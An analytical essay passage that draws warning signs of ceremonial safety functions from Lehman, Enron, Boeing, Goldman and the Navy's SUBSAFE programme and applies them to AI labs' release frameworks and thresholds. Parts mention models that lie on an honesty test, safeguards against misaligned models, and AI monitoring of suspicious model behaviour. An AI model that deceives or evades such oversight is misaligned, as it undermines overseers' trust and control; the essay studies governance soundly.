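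At Boeing, the delegate who worried about MCAS in June 2016 lost the argument to colleagues on the project, which then carried on. Under SUBSAFE's rules, the project would have needed the technical authority's agreement to continue. The authority might still have been wrong, as Boeing's test pilots were, but it would not have had a delivery date to meet.

SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go to sea. Workers sign a record of each weld and test, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, there is no basis for certification, however good the work was. Enron's approval sheets, by contrast, came pre-ticked, which put the burden of proof on anyone who objected.

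The separation isn't perfect. The safety office sits inside the directorate responsible for undersea warfare, and the official who certifies a new submarine is the executive in charge of submarine programmes. The protection comes mainly from the approvals this official needs before certifying. Many of the designers and senior managers also go along on the sea trials, which presumably gives them a personal stake in the submarine's safety.

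Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan spoke in 2003. It had lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine had sunk.

Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large drop, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. Submarines changed enormously over the period, and improvements made well before Thresher may not show up in an average that goes back to 1915. The Navy also has no competitor trying to launch first, and its own people go to sea in the submarines it certifies.

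The programme also needed intervention to stay strong. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation, and in 1985 it set up the separate safety office. After audits and several component failures raised concerns, a group of senior engineers inspected the programme. They found complacency "fostered by past success", and people were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The problem was not visible in the accident record, because no certified submarine had sunk in the two decades before the review.

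## The warning signs the failures share

Lehman, Enron and Boeing were in different businesses, but their safety functions went wrong in some of the same ways. Eight features look like possible warning signs. Each also has an innocent explanation, and some appear in organisations that avoided disaster, so finding one is a reason to ask more questions.

### Limits that move when the firm reaches them

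In May 2007 Lehman agreed to make its largest single investment, in the property company Archstone, although it was clear that the deal would take the bank past its limit on total risk. According to Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, its managers responded by raising the limit. Lehman persistently exceeded the new limit in the second half of 2007, and its managers raised it again at the end of the year.

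Goldman Sachs, a rival investment bank, seems to have handled its risk limits in a very similar way. On 8 February 2007 its mortgage department received a permanent limit of $35 million on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it was likely to lose in a day. The department exceeded the limit four days later. By the end of the month the risk managers had granted temporary limits of $50 million, $60 million and $90 million, and the department was already over the $60 million limit when they granted it. By mid-August its VaR had reached $110 million. These figures come from *PART 19* (2011), a reposted extract from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on the financial crisis.

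Yet Goldman was among the few firms that limited their mortgage losses, as Varma points out in *Levin-Coburn Report and Goldman Risk Management*. Varma also accuses Goldman of dumping bad securities on its customers, so it succeeded only in protecting itself.

Goldman's chief risk officer, Craig Broderick, gave an innocent explanation for the higher limits in *Testimony by Craig Broderick to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*. He said that the bank deliberately set limits that traders would sometimes exceed, because this made them talk to the risk managers. But Lehman had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that its limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". It therefore helps to find out what a firm had said a limit was for before anyone reached it.

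Broderick also said that the mortgage department's VaR had risen from $13 million to $85 million in three months because prices had become more volatile, while many of its positions had shrunk. For a simple portfolio,

VaR = k × P × σ,

where P is the size of the position, σ is how much its price typically moves in a day, and k depends on how cautious the estimate is. If the positions had shrunk by a fifth, volatility would have had to rise about eightfold to produce Broderick's figures. The Senate subcommittee put more weight on the department's large bets that mortgage securities would fall. Both explanations could be right, because such a bet hardly affects VaR while the market is calm. An investigator could ask for a calculation that separates the change in P from the change in σ, preferably one that somebody made before approving the higher limit.

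It also matters who wanted the measure changed. In August 2007 a Goldman trader who thought VaR overstated his risk asked a colleague how quickly he could get it revised to "a more realistic number". He may have been right, but he also stood to gain from the change. When Lehman raised its firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007, it also changed how it calculated the limit. The old method would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower, and the chief risk officer had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion.

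The clearest difference between the two banks is that Goldman's top executives eventually made its traders reduce their bets. In February they ordered the traders to do so "even if it costs us some money". In August, when VaR for the whole firm was above its own limit of $150 million, one of Goldman's two presidents told the traders to "get down now". The department's VaR fell after both orders. Both came within two weeks of the end of a financial quarter, so the executives may partly have wanted better figures for the public accounts. But the department's temporary limit fell from $110 million in late August to $80 million in December, which suggests that the August order had some lasting effect. The restraint came from the top executives, while the risk managers had mostly just raised the limit.

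Counting revisions alone would be misleading. The Navy changed SUBSAFE's certification criterion 37 times in its first 11 years, according to Sullivan, and later changed what the programme covered, partly because submarines had become better at recovering from flooding. Such a revision should come with a technical reason that an engineer outside the project can check.

### Tests that leave out the largest risk

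A stress test estimates how much a firm would lose in a severe but possible scenario, and it can become outdated as the firm's business changes. Lehman's tests covered the securities it traded but left out assets such as commercial property. This did little harm while Lehman owned few of those assets, but from 2006 it bought many more. In 2008 its staff tried adding the missing assets and found possible losses of $9.4 billion in one test and $13.4 billion in another. The tests Lehman had shared with the SEC all showed losses of less than $4 billion.

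Enron and Boeing had the same kind of gap in their checks. Enron checked the price of deals that had no substance, and Boeing made MCAS stronger without analysing what a sensor failure would then do.

Every test leaves something out, and there may be a good reason. SUBSAFE, for example, doesn't cover fire or the reactor because other programmes do. To check whether an omission is justified, an investigator can compare a list of the firm's largest risks with a list of what its tests cover, and ask who is responsible for any risk that appears only on the first. It is also useful to know when the lists were last compared, especially if the firm has changed its strategy since then.

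A second measure can also expose a gap. For much of 2007, Goldman's VaR showed its mortgage risk increasing, while a measure based on how much investors demanded to be paid for credit risk showed it decreasing. The disagreement gave managers a reason to look at the positions themselves, but it could also have let them choose the number they preferred.

### Reviewers who answer to the business

In 2006 and 2007 Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line. Enron's chief accounting officer and Boeing's delegates had similar conflicts of interest. Even honest reviewers in this position can become lenient, because they often have to decide whether a doubtful assumption is acceptable, and accepting it avoids an argument with their boss.

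But every firm pays its own reviewers, and people who work closely with the business may notice problems that an isolated department would miss. An organisation chart can also give false reassurance. The supervisors who compared 11 banks found no problem with formal independence, even at the banks with heavy losses. A record of who decided each reviewer's last bonus, and of what happened to the pay of reviewers who had objected to something profitable, would be more useful evidence.

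### Approvals that become forms

Enron's pre-ticked approval sheets are the plainest example. Once a signature becomes routine, each signer can assume that somebody else has done the checking.

Paperwork alone is a poor sign that a safety function is ceremonial, since SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, runs on weld records, checklists and signatures. Its auditors examine a planned sample of the work and inspect some of the installed equipment. An investigator could similarly choose ten approvals at random and ask what evidence each signer had and when they had it. The investigator could also ask how many forms the reviewers had sent back for more work.

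Lehman does not fit this pattern well, because its risk staff did more than fill in forms. Its chief risk officer and the head of its credit business wanted to keep enforcing a limit on the size of single deals, but three higher-ranking executives overruled them.

### Bad news that stops below the board

Enron's board never heard the treasurer's complaint about the finance chief, and Boeing's chief engineer on the 737 MAX did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor. Bad news tends to get milder as it moves up a company, because each manager has to summarise it and would rather report a problem that is under control.

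Lehman is a partial exception, because its managers did report limit breaches to the board, although Valukas found that the reports were not always prompt or detailed enough. In January 2008 a board committee received papers showing that the stress tests left out property and private equity. None of the directors Valukas asked about this remembered noticing it.

Managers have to leave things out of their reports to the board because directors have limited time. An investigator can judge whether they left out too much by taking one known problem, comparing what the staff wrote about it with what the board received, and checking how much later the board received it. At Goldman, traders sometimes wrote directly to the two presidents, and one senior manager complained that this made the traders harder to manage. Varma thinks Goldman coped as well as it did only because it bypassed its usual hierarchy.

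### Objectors who move and posts that stay empty

Enron's treasurer moved to another job after objecting to the partnerships. According to Valukas, Lehman's top market-risk post was empty throughout 2007 and 2008, and its top credit-risk post from August 2006 to June 2007. Both posts reported directly to the chief risk officer, so she had fewer senior colleagues to back her up while the bank was taking on more risk.

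Vacancies can have ordinary causes. Lehman's previous head of market risk had moved to another senior risk job there, and specialists can be hard to find. Even the Navy struggled to add engineers. Sullivan said that it had hired more than 1,000 for a net gain of only 300, and that he was worried about whether it could keep providing adequate technical support to its submarine programmes. An investigator could ask when the firm began looking for a replacement, whether it filled senior trading or engineering jobs faster, and whether the stand-in had the same authority. If an objector has moved, the investigator should ask who suggested it and whether anyone kept pressing the objection.

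### Outsiders who rely on the safety function

In October 2007 the SEC's staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a risk limit the bank had recently raised. They asked whether Lehman had reported the breach to the right people internally, but did not tell it to reduce the risk. The outside regulator was then checking only whether the bank's internal risk function had followed its procedure. Enron's board and its auditor each relied on the other's review for reassurance, and the FAA depended on Boeing's delegates to tell it which issues mattered.

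An outside body may run its own tests and still not act on the results. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised two tests of whether Lehman could survive a run, and Lehman failed both. The New York Fed then drew up a new set of assumptions, according to the examiner's report, as quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *a few words on lehman* (2010). New assumptions can help show how much more cash a bank needs, but neither the New York Fed nor the SEC ordered Lehman to correct the weakness. The New York Fed considered itself a lender with no authority over Lehman.

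A regulator has to rely on some of a firm's own work because it cannot repeat all of it. The SEC supervised Goldman under the same voluntary programme as Lehman, so weak supervision does not explain why Goldman did so much better. The useful questions to ask about an outside checker are what it has examined for itself in the past year and when it last made the firm change something.

### Safety functions that firms use to reassure outsiders

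Lehman told the SEC that its limit was a "binding constraint", and the rating agency Moody's also believed the limit restrained the bank. Such reassurance makes outsiders less likely to check. But a firm whose safety function works will also want people to know about it. Sullivan praised SUBSAFE to Congress, and Broderick defended Goldman's risk management there.

An investigator can compare a firm's assurances with its internal decisions from the same period. Lehman told the SEC that its businesses were already behaving as if a limit on single deals were in force, but by July 2007 it had agreed to about 30 deals above that limit. A specific promise is more useful than a vague one because an investigator can check it against the records.

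### Which signs separate failure from success

The table ranks the signs by how well they separate the three failures from SUBSAFE and Goldman. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Warning sign | Lehman | Enron | Boeing | SUBSAFE | Goldman, 2007 | Can outsiders see it before a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests leave out the largest risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Seldom |
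| Bad news stops below the people who could act | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Seldom |
| Reviewers answer to the business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, by its own account | Often |
| Outside checker relies on the safety function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Sometimes |
| Limits move, or the firm waives them | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Only if the firm publishes them |
| Objectors move or senior posts stay empty | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Often, for senior posts |
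| Approval becomes a form | No | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Seldom |
| Firm cites the function to reassure outsiders | Yes | Yes, after the collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five cases are too few for a precise ranking, and one more well-documented success could change the order. SUBSAFE's good marks also describe its rules and usual practice, but the program grew complacent in the mid-1980s and came close to letting its limits move.

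Outsiders can't see most of the signs that best distinguish the failures from the other cases. Public reassurance is the easiest sign to see but the least useful. For a journalist or an investor, reporting lines are probably the best compromise. A director can do much better by asking what the tests leave out. Moving limits would rank higher if the sign covered only firms that raise their limits and are never made to cut back. This narrower sign does not fit Goldman, but it fits Lehman until the spring of 2008, when Lehman began a systematic effort to reduce its commercial property risk.

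Some of these signs appear years before the loss. Enron's board granted its first waiver about two and a half years before the bankruptcy, and Lehman stopped enforcing its limit on single deals in late 2006, almost two years before it failed. Reporting lines and empty posts can also be visible early. Gaps in the tests also exist early, but only someone who understands the business will recognise them. Investigators usually find pre-ticked forms and softened warnings only when they read the emails after a loss, although a good audit can find them sooner.

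### Why the signs should not become a score

Finding, say, five of the eight signs can be weaker evidence that a function is ceremonial than the count suggests, because several signs can have a single cause. Suppose that each of five signs is twice as common in ceremonial functions as in sound ones, and that an investigator initially thinks the two kinds of function equally likely. If the signs are independent, finding all five multiplies the odds that the function is ceremonial by 2⁵, or 32, and raises the probability to 97%. But if one powerful business head causes all five, so that they always appear together, they count as one sign, and the probability is only 67%.

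A score would also give a vacant post the same weight as a stress test that leaves out most of the firm's risk, though a firm with only the second problem could be in far more danger.

Firms could also improve their score without becoming safer. They could fill the empty post with someone who has no authority, move the risk department on the organisation chart, or abolish a limit so that nobody can breach it. Lehman used transactions called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet around the end of each reporting period, which made it look less indebted than it was. When a warning sign disappears, the investigator should check whether the firm is taking less risk in the middle of the quarter.

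## Who can stop a release at an AI lab, and whether the thresholds hold

OpenAI's safety staff can advise against releasing a model, but its chief executive, or somebody he chooses, makes the decision. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

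Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions that version required, which it encouraged and which it merely allowed. Their paper's title gives their conclusion, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. A guarantee is a lot to ask of an internal policy, though, and even the Navy's SUBSAFE programme allows departures from its standards. But the people who approve those departures are not responsible for the schedule, whereas OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for its revenue and release dates as well as its risks.

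Anthropic involves more people in the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under earlier versions of the policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether to proceed with a model that had reached a threshold. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also leads the company's science, took over the post in October 2024. An officer of that rank is hard to ignore, but he is partly judging his own research.

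In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it rests partly on marginal risk. The Trust's members help choose Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. Suppose existing models carry a 5% chance of some disaster and a new one would raise it to 5.5%. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, and the lab might reasonably think that holding back would achieve little. But ten releases that each added half a point would take the risk from 5% to 10%. A lab under competitive pressure will be tempted to justify a release by its low marginal risk, so it makes sense to require more signatures when somebody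 uses that argument.

Anthropic's founders can probably still get their way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's public share offering, concluded that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes over once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

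The other large labs have published less about who decides on a release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left approval to internal governance bodies, and Meta's left it to a leadership team. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI checked twelve companies' frameworks for a dedicated executive risk officer. Only Anthropic's described such a post in detail. G42's, Cohere's and Microsoft's mentioned something similar, but those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. Most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

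SaferAI's overall scores were low, ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Its benchmark came from industries such as nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules, so a young industry was bound to score badly. It is more useful to compare the companies with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. A company can write down who has the power to stop a release without any scientific breakthrough. However, the scores are based on documents, so they cannot show who wins an argument inside the company.

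### Models and training runs that labs held back

Labs have sometimes given up time or sales for safety. The table lists some of the better-known cases.

| Date | What the lab did | Reason it gave | Who seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 only with stronger safeguards | It could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons | Anthropic, applying its framework |
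| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, then released it in August | More safety tests | Chief executive Sam Altman announced it |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic's leaders, who said the framework did not require it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model | Better security and alignment | Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it |
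| November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse needed to improve | Amodei announced it |

Only the first case clearly shows a binding limit. Anthropic's rules at the time required the stronger safeguards unless it could show that the model was below the threshold. It couldn't show this, so it added the safeguards and still released the model, as the framework intended.

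In the later cases, top executives imposed the restraint, much as they did at Goldman Sachs in 2007 when they ordered the mortgage traders to cut their bets. In the earlier notation for bank limits, the executives lowered x*, the amount of risk the firm wanted to take, and the limit L had little effect. Such restraint can work very well, but it lasts only as long as the executives want it to.

The safety staff may have influenced these decisions by persuading the chief executive weeks before he announced them. A safety team that wins its arguments early leaves few formal objections on record, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team was persuasive or the chief executive was already cautious. A director could find out by asking for the memos that preceded each announcement.

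### The six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced at the end of November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. No incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

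The delay seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Mowshowitz read the company's October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that most of Amodei's proposals needed the whole industry to take part. A month later, Anthropic had delayed a training run on its own. Stronger evidence would be an internal schedule from early autumn showing that the computers and data were ready for a November start. If they weren't, part of the six-week delay would have happened anyway.

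Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

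Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks. The figure is low because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run will presumably benefit from those improvements when it starts.

Anthropic's other experiment may matter more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays can add up because the wait applies to every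 new model, whereas a postponed training run happens once. These forecasts all come from a single model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

The forecasts also measure time, while the stated purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment. A six-week delay would be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix a serious weakness in how it guards its weights, even if dangerous AI arrived no later. An investigator could ask what standard the company has to meet before training starts, who will judge whether it has met it, and what happens if it hasn't by January. If training would begin in January regardless, the company has rescheduled it without setting itself a limit.

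A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also giving something up by moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. These transfers are easier to check than a standard of alignment, because the company can count the researchers and see whether they are still in their new roles in a year.

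### Thresholds that did not stop a release

Sometimes a model reaches a threshold and the lab releases it anyway. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects several recent disputes of this kind. She writes from the side of The Midas Project, a watchdog that made some of the accusations, so she is partly arguing the case against the labs.

The clearest case is xAI's. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. That makes some sense if the concern is a chatbot deceiving its users, but xAI had adopted the threshold to guard against losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater for a model that acts on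 a computer by itself. xAI could also easily have written an exemption for coding models into the framework a week earlier.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A result just under a limit can mean that the limit worked and the developers improved the model until it passed. It can also mean that they adjusted the model to the test. One percentage point proves little in any case. If a test had 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 points.

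The dispute over Google is less clear. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had done more and had also found Deep Think safe. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, which Gallagher took as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may have followed its rule without publishing the results, but for a week outsiders could not tell whether it had.

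### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguard

A more instructive dispute began the same month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Critics led by The Midas Project said that under the Preparedness Framework this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims its developers did not want. OpenAI had not shown that it had these safeguards.

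OpenAI's safety report was inconsistent. In the introduction, the company said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI's defence was that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task by itself over a long period. Let C stand for High capability in cybersecurity, A for long-range autonomy and S for the misalignment safeguards. The critics and OpenAI then read the rule differently:

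- the critics: if C, then S;
- OpenAI: if C and A, then S.

The two readings give the same answer for a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods. They differ for a model that is skilled at hacking but cannot work alone for long, and OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in this second group.

OpenAI's reading is defensible. A model that loses track of its task after an hour would struggle to carry out a harmful plan of its own, however good it is at hacking. Safeguards against misuse by people would still be necessary, but safeguards against the model itself might add little. OpenAI also admitted the discrepancy in its own report, where critics could find it. Boeing, by contrast, seems never to have shown the FAA its ten-second simulator result.

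The critics answer that the text was clear. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents closely, and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, both reached that conclusion. I find the critics' second argument stronger because it doesn't depend on the grammar. OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards therefore depend on a condition that nobody can properly measure, and in February the company treated a lack of proof that the model was autonomous as a reason to go without them. Under SUBSAFE, missing evidence would have counted against going ahead.

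The dispute resembles the argument of two Enron directors that the board had "applied" the code of ethics when it let Andrew Fastow run his partnerships. In both cases the wording left some room for interpretation, and the people who wanted to go ahead did the interpreting. The most useful evidence would be anything OpenAI wrote about the rule before it had the model's test results. Minutes from 2025 that described autonomy as a condition would largely vindicate the company, but if the narrower reading first appeared after the model had crossed the threshold, it would look much more like a waiver. It would also matter whether the Safety Advisory Group proposed that reading or was only given it.

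No independent body could settle the question before the release. OpenAI could at least keep the question from arising again by rewriting the sentence before its next model reached the threshold. Dropping the autonomy condition would reduce its freedom somewhat, while making the condition explicit would require a test for autonomy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Several rivals' frameworks lacked this commitment, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped it.

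Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, attributed the change partly to pressure on the company's capability assessments. He said that crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Kaplan told *Time* that the company could not make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

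Gallagher quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient, because the investors who fund enormous training runs would not tolerate rules that reduce their returns.

Karnofsky's argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it identifies a real weakness of strict limits. A limit reduces risk only if somebody admits that the firm has reached it. As a rough sketch,

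reduction in risk = p × r,

where p is the chance that the lab admits a model has crossed the threshold and r is how much the lab then reduces the risk. Suppose that a strict rule would remove 90% of the risk but the lab would admit a crossing only 20% of the time. The expected reduction is 18%. A milder rule that removed 30% of the risk, and that the lab applied honestly 80% of the time, would achieve 24%. With slightly different numbers the strict rule wins. Anthropic's change could therefore have made the policy more effective or less so, and the answer depends on how honest the measurements were before and how much the milder rule requires now.

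In November 2026 Anthropic provided some evidence on both points. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if capabilities advance by at least two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the speedup.

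Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. An estimate of 1.97 can't settle this, because if its standard error were 0.2, for example, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration, which can't be determined from a single number.

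On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the company was telling investors where its research was heading.

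Anthropic declared its threshold met based on a forecast, which counts in its favour. A company trying to avoid its own threshold would hardly do that, especially while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic could easily have defended waiting for the benchmarks, which would probably have delayed the declaration by several months. Outsiders can't check the forecast, however, because Anthropic redacted its predictions for future models from the material METR could discuss publicly. The company says publishing such information could help other developers speed up.

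The declaration had much less effect. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and have AI systems search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans security research, systematic alignment tests of its models, and further risk reports with outside review. More demanding steps appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The threshold therefore leads to more monitoring but does not by itself stop a training run.

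Three weeks later Amodei announced the training delay. The people who decided on it must have known about the threshold, but the announcement presents the higher standard as the company's choice, and the policy did not require it. The decision to stop this one run is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's reason in February for dropping the promise that would have forced Anthropic to pause, since as far as anyone can tell, competitors were no further behind in November than they had been then.

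### Learning or erosion

A company will usually describe a revision to its framework as learning from experience, whether the change improves the framework or weakens it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to tell the two kinds of revision apart. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from research on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, without anyone having to knowingly break a rule. Then a launch on a cold morning killed all seven people on board.

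If a lab is learning, it will probably revise its framework in response to new information about safety and make its thresholds stricter or more precise. If its standards are eroding, it will probably make revisions in response to competitors' moves, adopt more permissive language, and entrench clauses that relax the rules when rivals do. OpenAI's framework already has a clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

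By this test, Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause looks mostly like erosion, because the rule became more permissive and Kaplan gave competition as the reason. Karnofsky's account complicates this judgment, because discovering that a rule distorts measurements is still learning, even though the lesson is about the rule and not the models. The extra approval required for decisions based on marginal risk is also ambiguous, because it makes marginal risk harder to use as an excuse but also makes that excuse a permanent part of the policy.

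Later changes are harder to classify. Anthropic lists three new versions, which took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Redefining a threshold shortly before reaching it is a warning sign, as Lehman's rising limits showed. But Anthropic declared the new research threshold met within about four months of the July version, so if the change was meant to put the threshold out of reach, it failed.

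Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each recent version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, showing what wording changed. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It also found that outsiders could not easily tell this from sensible adaptation without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

Anthropic reported meeting one of its safety goals early. In February 2026 it set out to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The company judged its own success, but it had specified the comparison in advance, so it could have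 failed.

Barkett and colleagues call their test only a partial discriminator, and timing is its weakest part. Labs release models so often that almost any revision will follow a rival's move. Suppose that rivals' important releases arrive at random, on average once every three weeks. The chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e^(−30/21) ≈ 76%.

Even if five revisions were unrelated to rivals' releases, all five would come within 30 days after a release about a quarter of the time. Safety findings are also frequent, so a company could nearly always point to one. A fair study would compare the revisions with randomly chosen dates. One group would judge whether each revision made the rules stricter, without knowing its date, and another group would compile the list of events.

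The November delay fits neither pattern well. Anthropic became stricter without an incident to learn from, and against its competitive interest, or at least its interest in speed. The best clue to the reason is in Amodei's September essay, which says AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer. That is information about risk, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. The next version of the policy could show whether the lesson lasts, because Anthropic could write in the higher standard and name the person who can refuse to start a training run that falls short.

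## Independence, staffing and bad news inside AI labs

### Teams that closed or moved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told the press that it had never received close to a fifth.

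OpenAI explained that it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research. That can be a sensible way to organise safety work, since people who sit with the developers may spot problems earlier. OpenAI has continued to publish alignment research, and Leike soon began leading similar work at Anthropic, a rival.

If OpenAI broke its promise of computing power to the team, that is better evidence than the team's dissolution. OpenAI must have records of how much the team asked for and got, and a director could read them in an afternoon. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less each year, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023. If the total then tripled, the team's share would have fallen below 7%.

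In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. A third team, Mission Alignment, closed in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven members had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

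The last of the three closures in under two years probably adds little to the apparent pattern. According to Platformer, OpenAI created that team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A news report quoted on the personal website Ftrain likewise says the team's job was to communicate the mission to the public and to staff. A journalist who went by the name alone would mistake it for a second Superalignment, because "alignment" in AI research usually means getting a model to do what people intend.

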